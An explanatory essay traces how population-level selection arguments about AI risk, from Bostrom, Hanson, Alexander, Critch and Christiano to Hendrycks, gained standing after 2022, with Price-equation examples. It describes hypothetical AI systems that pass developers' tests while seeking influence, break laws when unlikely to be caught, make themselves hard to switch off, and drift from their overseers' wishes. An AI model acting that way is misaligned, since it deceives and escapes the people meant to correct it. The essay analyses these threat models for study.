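# Why population-level selection arguments regained standing in AI risk thought after 2022

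## What a population-level selection argument is

A population-level selection argument predicts which traits will become common in a population from which members leave the most copies, last longest or attract the most use. The prediction doesn't depend on what anyone intended. Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection is the best-known argument of this form. In writing about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the argument is roughly that competition among many AI systems for users, money and computing power, and competition among the firms and states that use them, spreads traits that are bad for people, such as a readiness to deceive, even if every developer would prefer otherwise.

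AI risk researchers knew this argument before 2022, but it was marginal in their field. More of them worried about a single very capable system with the wrong goals. Since 2023, the selection argument has appeared in widely read papers, research agendas and scientific journals. Several developments might explain the change, including the rise of competing laboratories and the mass use of chatbots, and each relates to a different part of the argument.

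### Variation, inheritance and differential fitness

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, which are the standard statement of when selection operates: members of a population differ from one another (variation), different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance). While all three hold, the population will change.

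The conditions don't require genes or scarcity, though people tend to associate both with evolution. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural transmission. Lewontin's example of selection without scarcity is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, it makes up a growing share of the total, though neither takes anything from the other. Similarly, two chatbots can both gain users in an expanding market while the faster-growing one becomes the typical chatbot.

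Later writers adjusted the wording. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that offspring must inherit the trait but need not inherit the fitness. If tall individuals have more offspring and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) also requires little resemblance between parents and offspring: offspring need only be more like their parents than like a randomly chosen member of the parental generation.

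Variation is easy to show for AI, since developers release different models and users steer the same model with different prompts (the written instructions a model receives). Inheritance takes several forms. A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which usually leaves much of its earlier behaviour in place. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an older one. Inheritance can also be looser. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) observes that developers base the next generation on their most successful systems and that rivals imitate them.

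Differential fitness could mean more users, more computing power or more running copies, and these don't always go together. A model with few human users may run in millions of copies on one company's automated tasks. Anyone making a selection argument has to choose which of these to count before others can test it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines fitness as the amount of computing power that humans allocate to a program's descendants.

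*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates all three conditions with 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision. The users start with different preferences about which model to use and what general direction to give it. Their assistants play games in groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looks at a random peer and may copy that peer's choices, with a probability that rises the more the peer's payoff exceeds their own. The models never reproduce, but users supply the inheritance by imitating more successful users. With some random variation added, the population stays near a typical mix of types without settling on a single one.

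On Godfrey-Smith's account, selection can operate through engineering and commerce. He says the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that variation may be directed, even towards what works. But he concedes that selection may explain less of the outcome when variation is directed this way, which matters a lot for AI because engineers direct most of the changes.

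Whether present AI systems meet the conditions depends on how strictly the conditions are interpreted. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside hold that they already apply. By contrast, according to a summary from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Eörs Szathmáry and Luc Steels, further developments, particularly in AI agents (systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools and little supervision), "may soon" produce systems that fulfil all criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. The two positions are probably closer than they look, since Lewontin's conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them shows little about which traits will spread, how fast, or whether something else will outweigh selection.

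### The Price equation

For that one needs some bookkeeping. George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published the equation that now bears his name in 1970. Give each variant in a population a number z for how much of some trait it has, and a number w for its fitness, here the factor by which it grows in one round. Write w̄ for the average fitness and Δz for the difference between a variant and its own descendants. The change in the average trait, Δz̄, is then

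Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where Cov is the covariance, positive when variants with more of the trait also tend to grow faster, and E is the average over the population, each variant counting in proportion to its share.

The derivation takes a few lines. Suppose a variant has share q at the start. After one round its share is qw/w̄ and its trait is z + Δz. Add up (qw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all variants to get the new average, and subtract the old average z̄. The part without Δz comes to [E(wz) − w̄z̄]/w̄, which is the covariance divided by w̄. The rest is E(wΔz)/w̄. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two parts selection and transmission. The selection term is change because some variants spread more than others. The transmission term is change because descendants differ from their sources. (Gardner measures fitness relative to the average, so w̄ equals 1 and drops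 out of his version.)

In a simple example, two AI assistants start with equal shares of a market. Assistant A flatters its users and assistant B does not, which we record as z = 1 for A and z = 0 for B. Users like flattery a little, so A grows by a factor of 1.10 in each cycle while B stays the same size.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share before | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Growth factor w | 1.10 | 1.00 |
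| Share after | 0.524 | 0.476 |
| Flattery z before | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Flattery z after, if developers correct A | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The average growth factor is 1.05 and the covariance is 0.025, so the selection term is 0.025/1.05, or about 0.024. If the assistants themselves stay the same, average flattery rises from 0.500 to 0.524 because A makes up a larger share of the population.

If A's developers notice the problem and cut its flattery by 0.05 each cycle, the transmission term in the first cycle is 0.5 × 1.10 × (−0.05)/1.05, or about −0.026. Adding this to the selection term gives a slightly negative total, so average flattery falls to about 0.498 even though users still favour A. A cut of about 0.045 would leave the average unchanged in that cycle, and with a smaller cut it would rise.

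Much of the dispute over selection arguments is about these two terms, covariance and transmission. Someone who says that competition will make AI systems deceptive is claiming both that deceptiveness covaries positively with fitness and that developers' corrections are too weak to cancel the effect. Someone who replies that developers design their systems on purpose is talking about the transmission term, and can be right about it even if the covariance is positive.

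The covariance is the slope of fitness on the trait multiplied by the variance of the trait, which in the example are 0.10 and 0.25. If every assistant on the market flattered equally, the variance would be zero and users would have nothing to select, however much they enjoyed flattery. The selection term also weakens as A, the flatterer, gains market share. If A's trait stays the same, the term falls to about a third of its starting size once A holds 90 percent of the market.

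### What the equation leaves open

The equation is true by definition, and Gardner stresses that it does not predict anything. A forecast also needs a model of why some variants do better and how descendants come to differ from their ancestors. The equation is useful because it separates these two causes of change, which look the same from outside.

Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how easily people confuse selection with changes introduced in copying. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each learner taking a song style from five singers of the previous generation. In the first run, learners preferred simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot details, which made the songs simpler. In the third, they preferred teachers with complex songs but forgot more than that preference could make up for.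 Average complexity fell in much the same way in all three runs, even though selection favored complex songs in the third.

So if chatbots become more flattering from one year to the next, that alone is not evidence of selection among them, because all the developers may have changed their training in the same direction. Selection can also occur without a trend. Godfrey-Smith discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon in which wealthier individuals have more offspring and wealth runs in families, yet average wealth stays the same because offspring tend to end up a little poorer than their parents.

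Transmission need not slow change, either. Developers who train on user approval may make every product more flattering, on top of any shift in market share. And once AI systems help design their successors, descendants may differ greatly from their parents after one generation. Harris models this case as a branching tree of programs and finds that, without extra assumptions, even average fitness need not rise. The simplest counterexample is a single line of descent in which each program designs one slightly less fit than itself, with no rivals for selection to favor.

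What the population consists of also matters. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the Price equation for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's high-scoring outputs more probable. They trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and rewarded only correct answers. Where the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation, and the equation's selection term closely tracked the change. This is good evidence that selection can amplify a trait nobody rewarded. But the population in the experiment is the possible outputs of one model, so the result isn't evidence about products competing for customers, where the variants, the fitness and the corrections are all different.

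### Competition that lasts

Lewontin's conditions are enough for a population to change, but a forecast of catastrophe also requires, among other things, that competition continue. If one actor can stop it, what spreads depends on that actor's intentions. A world in which one actor has enough power to end competition at the highest level is called a *singleton*. That actor could be a world government, a company or an AI system. The opposite is a *multipolar scenario*, in which several powerful AI systems, or actors using them, compete and none dominates. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, illustrates the contrast with a story he considers highly improbable, in which one well-meaning laboratory dominates the market and its researchers' intentions shape nearly all human-level AI.

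Selection also needs repetition. If the flattering assistant starts with 1 percent of the market and still grows 10 percent faster per cycle, it needs about 48 cycles to reach half. That takes four years if each cycle lasts a month. If each lasts a year, it takes nearly half a century, and much else will change in that time.

This connects the argument to an older debate about *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, while a slow one lasts years and has visible intermediate stages. A fast takeoff weakens the selection argument because it leaves few rounds of competition and makes it more likely that whoever gets there first becomes a singleton. But Hendrycks notes that the number of generations matters more than elapsed time, and that several generations of AI might fit into minutes. A fast takeoff could therefore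 still leave room for selection among programs inside a data centre, though it cuts short selection through customers, budgets and bankruptcies.

### What competes, and what people fear

Selection acts on competing firms, armies and states as well as on AI systems. Bankruptcy, for example, removes firms. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside compare a company that declines to adopt AI with a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms. Suppose every firm in an industry rents the same model, and the firms that let it act without human review grow faster. The industry drifts towards less human control even if the model never changes, because the trait that spreads is the firms' practice of skipping review.

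Selection at the two levels can favor opposite traits. Lewontin describes a mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle crowds out the normal kind inside the cell, but a fungus left with only the abnormal kind dies. Flattery by AI assistants could work similarly. Users might pick the assistant that praises their plans, and firms that follow its advice might then make worse plans and fall behind competitors. Evidence about which chatbots people like therefore doesn't by itself show which firms will prosper.

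Both levels of selection differ from the more familiar fear that a single *misaligned* system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) will seize power. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside call that danger "rogue AIs" and class its cause as internal to the system. They place evolutionary pressure under an AI race, where the cause is the environment. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise list selection pressures as one of seven risk factors in settings with many agents, and argue that work on making single systems safe will not necessarily deal with such risks. The fears overlap, because competition might favour systems that seek power. But a selection argument can hold even if no AI system plots or disobeys.

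### Standing and soundness

An argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. Its standing is how seriously a research community treats it, which shows in citations, the journals that publish it, funding, research agendas and surveys. Good evidence ought to raise an argument's standing, but fashion, a prominent advocate or the decline of a rival idea can too. An idea can also be widely accepted before it is well tested. Lewontin remarked in 1970 that biologists widely accepted selection on units other than the individual organism, such as molecules, populations and whole species, although almost nobody had verified it by experiment or in the field. So little testing did not make the idea false, but he found its acceptance remarkable in a discipline so suspicious of theory.

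## What was written before 2022, and when the revival began

Every step of the argument was in print before 2022. An early full version is "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), a book chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about competition among uploads, which are human minds running as software. Uploads can copy themselves quickly, so they could evolve very fast. Bostrom described two bad outcomes that could occur without anyone wanting them. In the first, uploads earn more by handing parts of their thinking to specialised programs, and the uploads that hand over the most multiply fastest, until nothing conscious is left. In the second, minds stay conscious but give up activities that earn nothing, such as play and art. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, could reliably prevent these outcomes, because groups that kept such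 activities for their own sake would be outcompeted by groups that didn't.

### Digital workers

Bostrom returned to the subject in a chapter on multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that introduced many readers to AI risk. The chapter begins with wages, according to *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group. Once software can do any job, human pay falls to roughly the price of the software, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and income goes to the owners of capital. The selection argument concerns population growth. If every new mind receives a share of a common fund, the lineages that multiply fastest claim the most, and numbers grow until resources run short. This doesn't happen if parents have to provide for their own offspring. One member of the group pointed out that settling space would only delay the shortage, since the volume within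 reach grows at most with the cube of time while a population can grow exponentially.

The companion guide, *Superintelligence 18*, covers the next part of the chapter, where Bostrom asks what kinds of minds such an economy would favour. Employers might copy workers who like working and switch off each copy when its task is done. In the long run, the minds that earn the most might have no experiences at all, which would leave an advanced civilisation with nobody to benefit from it. He adds that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection under new circumstances.

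The economist Robin Hanson considered much the same future and was less alarmed. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by "ems", or brain emulations. Employers copy the most productive ems in huge numbers, and competition among the copies drives wages down to about the cost of running them. This economy meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, because the scanned people differ, copies closely resemble their originals, and some people's copies find far more work than others'. Econlib (2016) quotes a passage in which biological humans mostly live in comfortable retirement away from the em cities, and objects that Hanson has a bizarre definition of "marginalized".

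In the reading group's comments, Hanson argued that a low wage is not like slavery, since ems would have no hunger, cold or sickness and could have luxurious surroundings. Another reader replied that ems who cared about luxury would lose out to ems who were indifferent to it and put all their attention into the job. Hanson answered that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Selection could remove a pleasant life only if it lowered a worker's output, and they disagreed about how much it would.

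### Traps and companies without people

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander took the argument beyond digital minds. He describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing some other value, until all have sacrificed it and none is ahead. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month before pollution costs, and each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter removes one farm's waste for $300 a month. If all the farms run filters, each earns $700. An owner who switches the filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. If every owner does the same, they all earn nothing.

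This trap doesn't need selection, because each owner can see the advantage and take it on purpose. Selection occurs if owners who keep their filters on go out of business and owners without filters buy their farms. Deliberate choice and selection often occur together, and writers on AI risk have tended to treat them as one, but they have different remedies. A binding agreement could free owners who all hate the situation, but it is less likely to help once those owners have gone out of business.

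*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, called the essay too pessimistic and argued that the outlook improves if people are assumed to be 95 percent selfish instead of 100 percent. Alexander put his hope in a "Gardener", his name for a singleton devoted to human values and powerful enough to end destructive competition.

Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) applied similar reasoning to firms. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery designs, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. Each decision is good for profits. If customers and suppliers do the same, companies may end up trading mainly with one another, and economic activity may drift away from anything people want, even if no computer rebels.

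For most of the period before 2022, AI risk researchers still concentrated on singletons. Many expected a fast takeoff that would leave little time for competition, and one system with a fixed goal was easier to reason about than an economy. Even selection arguments tended to recommend a singleton, which led back to the problem of giving one system the right goals.

### From digital minds to machine learning

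Between 2019 and 2020, several writers moved the discussion away from uploads and closer to the AI that companies were building. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that advanced AI would arrive as "comprehensive AI services". These would be many systems that each do bounded tasks, including AI research, with no need for a single agent to run them all. His proposal therefore included the population of AI systems that the selection argument needs and that a singleton scenario lacks, though he did not predict that harmful traits would spread and thought that services could help check one another.

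Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published "What failure looks like" on an online forum in March 2019. In the first part, he argued that machine learning is good at improving measured results, so institutions that rely on it might lower reported crime without lowering crime, or raise customers' satisfaction scores without helping them. The second part is about what he called influence-seeking patterns. Training searches through a vast number of possible ways for a system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own sake may score well, because behaving helpfully gets it kept and used. Developers who test for such systems may then retain the ones best at passing the tests. Christiano compared this to the way competitive economies and natural ecosystems produce patterns that expand their own influence. He feared that a war or other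 shock could cause many such systems to fail at once, after people had come to depend on them.

Christiano was describing selection inside training, similar to the process that Soubki and colleagues later measured on arithmetic questions. The selection he described could happen even at a company with no rivals. In his account, competition mostly explains why people would put such systems in charge of so much.

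In a 2019 article, the AI governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe argued that sorting AI dangers into accidents and misuse leaves out a third kind, structural risk, in which a technology changes the incentives that everyone faces. If image analysis lets one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles, for example, the second country has a reason to fire early in a crisis, even though the software works perfectly and nobody has misused it. This argument is about incentives, and it would be a selection argument only if it also explained why some actors or practices replace others.

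In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger circulated a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). They sorted problems by how many people and how many AI systems are involved, from one person instructing one system to many people instructing many systems. Most alignment research addressed the first case. Critch and Krueger argued that solving it would leave much of the danger that arises when many people instruct many systems. They also warned that unemployment from automation could lead gradually to extinction, since an economy that doesn't need people's work may eventually stop providing for them.

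### The production web

ARCHES had few concrete stories about how this could end in extinction, and Critch (2021) set out to supply them in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. The first begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their jobs, and companies that don't automate fall behind.

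The most automated companies negotiate faster, and they begin to trade mainly with one another, forming a "production web" that spans materials, construction, utilities and precision manufacturing. One member creates an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced nearly all the staff at most of these companies, with generous severance. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Consumers receive many cheap goods, which makes it hard to show in court that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on the web too much to shut it down. Arable land, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until humans die out.

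Critch then changed the details. In the second version, companies automate engineering before management. In the third, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand more detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either do the same or lose significance. All three versions end the same way. In a fourth, most of the same events happen in little more than a year, and automated organisations make deals in a digital currency.

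The versions share what Critch called a *robust agent-agnostic process*. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, because it matters little who walks in front. Critch thought competitive pressure to produce worked like this. If one company declines to automate, another takes its place, and aligning or shutting down a particular AI system may change only who does what. Regulators could instead weaken the pressure, or companies could find ways of cooperating that they all trust.

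Such a process can be driven by selection, imitation or deliberate choice, and the production web has all three. Slow companies fall behind, managers copy what works for rivals, and governments knowingly relax their rules. The stories are therefore only partly selection arguments.

### Would aligned firms still serve their shareholders?

The comments under the post contain perhaps the most careful pre-2022 debate about the argument. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, wrote that the disasters seemed to happen because the AI systems were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano pressed the same point, arguing that an aligned firm would also automate, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, and could then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted, which presumably includes breathable air. He asked at what point the goal of benefiting shareholders disappears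 if every machine involved has that goal, and why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain the danger to the board.

Critch's main answer was that alignment comes in degrees. In his example, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly for corrections. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all stop, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch also calculated that if a system is 99.99 percent aligned and the shortfall compounds over a million steps, almost no alignment is left. He used this to show that nearly perfect alignment shouldn't be treated as perfect, though real errors need not compound like that, since people can correct them along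 the way.

Christiano did not accept that the executive in this story was nearly aligned. To him, a system that keeps the board content day to day while drifting from what the board really wants was a central example of the problem alignment research exists to solve.

He also doubted that caring about people would cost a firm much. He estimated that if the average owner saves 99 percent of their income and one owner saves only 95 percent, that owner's share of the world falls by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. The loss is smaller under the simplest assumption, that the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income saved. In that case, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000 raised to the power 0.95/0.99, or about 6,900, and the owner keeps 69 percent of the original share. So people could spend several times as much of their income on themselves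 as the average owner does and keep most of their position. In terms of the Price equation, Christiano was saying that the covariance between neglecting humans and growing is close to zero once firms can align their AI.

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he thought the danger would come earlier. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficiency emerges in one of them and grows in steps too small to prompt the leaders of both cultures to regulate it together. The second culture then has to tolerate a similar subculture to keep up. Christiano asked why the efficiency-minded group should win, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest for future influence. Critch replied that their easiest way to gain influence would often be to invest in or copy the efficiency-minded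 group, which assumes that the group is already ahead.

Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, added that the United States and its allies, together with China, account for about two-fifths of the world's economy and an even larger share of its AI industry. Their governments have regulated companies over threats much less serious than imminent extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, he argued, these governments would learn of the danger and could force a slowdown. Critch still put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity went extinct this century, and at most about 3 percent on a takeover by a single power.

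I think Christiano had the better of the exchange on firms that are truly aligned.

Critch never identified a profitable action that such a firm would have to refuse. His case is stronger for firms whose AI is good enough to sell but not to trust without supervision, because supervision takes time and money, and firms that skip it gain an advantage.

### What researchers believed in 2020

A survey from August 2020 gives some idea of the argument's standing before the revival. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and to say which scenario had probably led to it. Earlier surveys had mostly asked how likely a catastrophe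 was, as Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* recounts.

Respondents assigned probabilities to five named scenarios and to "other scenarios." The five were takeover by a single hostile system, familiar from *Superintelligence*; one scenario from each of the two parts of Christiano's post; war made worse by AI; and deliberate misuse. Each of these had a median probability between 10 and 12.5 percent. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, at 20 percent.

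Although these medians were similar, respondents disagreed sharply. Every scenario was given a probability of 70 percent or more by at least one respondent, and nearly all respondents gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less. They also reported low confidence, with a median self-rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

No option in the survey described competition selecting for harmful traits across an economy. The closest was Christiano's second part, where the selection happens mainly in training. Some supporters of the broader argument may have chosen "other", but so did people with quite different worries, and most of the scenarios that respondents wrote in had no public write-up. The survey therefore doesn't measure how many researchers believed the selection argument, but it does show that the argument was not prominent enough in 2020 for Clarke, Carlier and Schuett to include it as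 a separate option when they drew up their list from the best-known scenarios.

The survey also shows that the singleton story was already losing ground. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for a single-system takeover since entering the field. They didn't necessarily find it less plausible in itself, because the probabilities had to add up to 100 and newer scenarios may have taken some of the share.

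### Three possible dates

The revival could have begun with the forum posts of 2019 to 2021, with Hendrycks's paper of March 2023, or with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025. Hendrycks's paper stated the argument in openly evolutionary terms, and *Gradual Disempowerment* described how people could lose influence as AI replaces them. Later posts that link to Critch's can be counted from the list under his post, which covers LessWrong, where much of the field's discussion takes place, and the related Effective Altruism Forum. A text published on both forums counts twice.

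| Year | Posts linking to Critch's post |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from April) | 20 |
| 2022 | 31 |
| 2023 | 30 |
| 2024 | 12 |
| 2025 | 13 |
| 2026 (to August) | 2 |

Researchers on these forums were thus discussing the production web well before March 2023. Some were already using evolutionary language, to judge by titles such as "Intelligence or Evolution?" (October 2021) and "Motivations, Natural Selection, and Curriculum Engineering" (December 2021). The number of links did not clearly jump after Hendrycks's paper either. Nine of the links from 2023 date from January to March, including four in posts about LessWrong's yearly review of old posts, and 21 date from the rest of the year.

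The count is a weak guide to later years because links to any post tend to dwindle as it ages, and after 2023 a writer who wanted to cite the argument could choose Hendrycks instead, or from 2025 Kulveit and colleagues. Writers can also link to a post without agreeing with it. In the review comments, one alignment researcher called Critch's post among the most important ever written on AI doom and said he made everyone he mentored study it. He added that Drexler's work already contained the insight, but that nobody had taken it up because the work was unreadable. Another reviewer thought the post was well written but a distraction from the bigger problems, which he believed were about agents.

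The places where the argument was published suggest a later date for the revival. Before 2022 it appeared in books, blogs, forum posts, an institute's report and a research agenda. The journal articles among the predecessors that Critch listed covered related subjects, such as races between laboratories, or mentioned the argument only briefly. Turchin and Denkenberger, for example, included an ascended economy in their 2018 classification of AI risks. Critch complained in 2021 that the people who thought technically about extinction risk and those who thought technically about group processes barely overlapped. The 2023 overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside and the 2025 report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues both include selection in a general scheme of AI risks. AI Impacts, a research group that catalogues arguments about AI risk, also has a separate entry for destructive competition,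 in which selection favours whatever behaviour survives well.

The evidence fits a revival that began among specialists between 2019 and 2021 and reached a wider audience from 2023. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, came too late to have started it, but gave the worry about firms and institutions a name that has remained in use.

"Revival" slightly overstates the change, because the argument had never had high standing in AI risk thought. The word best fits the mechanism, which Bostrom had described in 2004 and which was then a side topic for a decade. Bostrom and Hanson applied it to scanned human brains, which nobody could yet make, but by 2021 Critch was applying it to business software, and companies were soon selling early versions of that software.

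## The 2023 argument that selection will favour selfish AI systems

In March 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which set out the argument for a wide audience. He had written most of it the year before. In a June podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Why Evolution Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he said he had delayed publication until there was something more like an arms race, so that readers would find the paper more plausible. When the paper came out, Microsoft and Google were openly competing. The race therefore affected when he published, and probably how people received the paper, but he had reached his conclusion before it began.

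Hendrycks argues from two premises. The first is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition can weaken the effect of safety measures. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. But because the first premise is only that selection may dominate, the argument shows only that AI systems may turn out selfish. In slides for his course on machine learning safety, Hendrycks drops the "may", and his main claim is that selection will dominate and advanced AI will be selfish.

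### Selfishness without malice

Hendrycks uses "selfish" as evolutionary biologists do, to describe behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, such as its genes, at the expense of others. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats the ant and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke has no ill will towards the ant. Software that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is often selfish in this sense, and an AI system that helps other AI systems but not people is too.

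This definition makes the conclusion easier to reach, but also less alarming than it sounds. A translation program that puts translators out of work already counts as selfish. The definition also doesn't specify motives. A system that sincerely cared about its users might spread because of that care, much as a parent's love for a child helps the parent's genes to spread. Hendrycks's argument for catastrophe therefore requires selection to favour more specific traits, such as deception and the pursuit of power.

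### The three conditions

To argue that AI systems will vary, Hendrycks relies mostly on the advantages of having many different systems. Several models that pool their answers are usually more accurate than one, and a population of identical copies would share every weakness. He also told the Future of Life Institute that small specialised models are better suited to simple jobs such as sorting text into categories. These are good reasons to expect variety, and AI systems already varied widely in 2023.

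On inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention, the podcast's host objected that developers train each new model from scratch. Hendrycks argues in the paper that they still reuse successful designs, data and training environments. This reuse satisfies the condition, but how closely new systems resemble their predecessors also matters. If successors keep only a tenth of the difference between the most-copied systems and the average one, selection moves the population only a tenth as far in each generation as it would if they kept all of it.

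Hendrycks uses web browsers as a real example of differential fitness. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated the market, partly because users could not remove it from their computers. But it became slow and insecure, and people left for rivals such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft ended support for it in 2022, and its newer browser uses the same technology as Chrome. The example shows that software can evolve in his sense, with imitation by rivals as a form of inheritance. But it does not support the second premise, because Chrome won by offering features that users wanted.

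"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" lists harmful traits that might help an AI system spread, such as appearing useful without being so and being hard to switch off. If a company has built its daily operations around one system but can easily do without another, it will probably keep the first. Dan Hendrycks, who wrote the paper, told the Future of Life Institute that this requires no scheming by the system, which may simply happen to run critical infrastructure.

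His evidence that competition has already eroded safety comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which later learned chess by playing against itself, could easily have beaten Deep Blue, but people could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models have abilities that their developers did not foresee, and within days of ChatGPT's release users had got it to explain how to build a bomb.

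These facts are undisputed, but they show that developers accepted opacity in exchange for performance, which falls short of showing that selection favours selfishness. When the podcast's host asked whether safety had declined relative to capability, Hendrycks said that capability could improve safety as well as harm it. A household robot with common sense, for example, is less likely to put the cat in the oven.

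### Breaking the law without getting caught

The paper's best-known example comes from a story that Hendrycks labels fictional and speculative. In it, companies give AI agents open-ended goals, along with limits on how to pursue them. Responsible companies tell their agents "don't break the law", while others say "don't get caught breaking the law" or let them risk breaking it when the fines don't exceed the profits. An agent with a looser rule has more options, so it should generally do better.

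Suppose, for illustration, that breaking a rule would earn a company $100,000 and that the fine is $1 million. The strict agent always obeys the rule. The loose agent breaks it whenever the chance of getting caught is below 10 percent, so on average it never does worse than the strict agent. If the chance is 5 percent, it breaks the rule and gains $50,000 on average. If the chance is 20 percent, breaking the rule would lose $100,000 on average, so it obeys and does just as well as the strict agent.

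The reasoning assumes that the agent can estimate the odds correctly and that customers and insurers won't pay extra to deal with a company whose AI reliably obeys the law, though they might. The advantage also depends on enforcement, since at a 5 percent chance of detection, a fine above $2 million would remove it. Hendrycks offers no data on how often AI agents get such opportunities or how much they could gain, so the example shows only how selection could favour lawbreaking.

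His claim that the pace of evolution depends on generations rather than years is also partly hypothetical. He imagines AI systems changing their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. On the podcast, he described the smallest step as a system updating itself from experience while in use. But selection requires variants that exist at the same time. A system that revises itself a thousand times doesn't compete with its earlier versions unless someone keeps them running. In 2023, the AI generations that competed for customers were mostly product releases, which came months apart. Millions of generations in a human lifetime would require AI systems that produce and test their successors with very little human involvement.

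### Why kindness might not extend to people

Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving the colony. To support the second premise, Hendrycks therefore has to explain why AI systems would not be similarly kind to people, and he looks for a reason in the main explanations of altruism.

Reciprocity sustains cooperation when helpers can expect something in return, either from those they helped or from others who hear about it. Hendrycks expects this to work between people and AI systems only while people have something to offer. Once AI systems think far faster than people, working with them would mostly slow the systems down, and the systems would do better to deal with one another. He says the same about trade.

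Kin selection is altruism towards relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that selection favours helping when rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is how closely they are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, so dying to save three of them can pay in evolutionary terms. Between an AI system and a person r is close to zero, so almost no benefit is large enough. Between copies of the same model it is close to one, which would favour AI systems that look after their own kind. (The paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but its conclusion doesn't depend on the slip.)

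Group selection has a similar problem. Groups whose members help one another can outcompete groups whose members don't, but if people add nothing to a group of AI systems, groups without people will outcompete groups that include them. Group selection also tends to make groups hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their troop and attack other troops.

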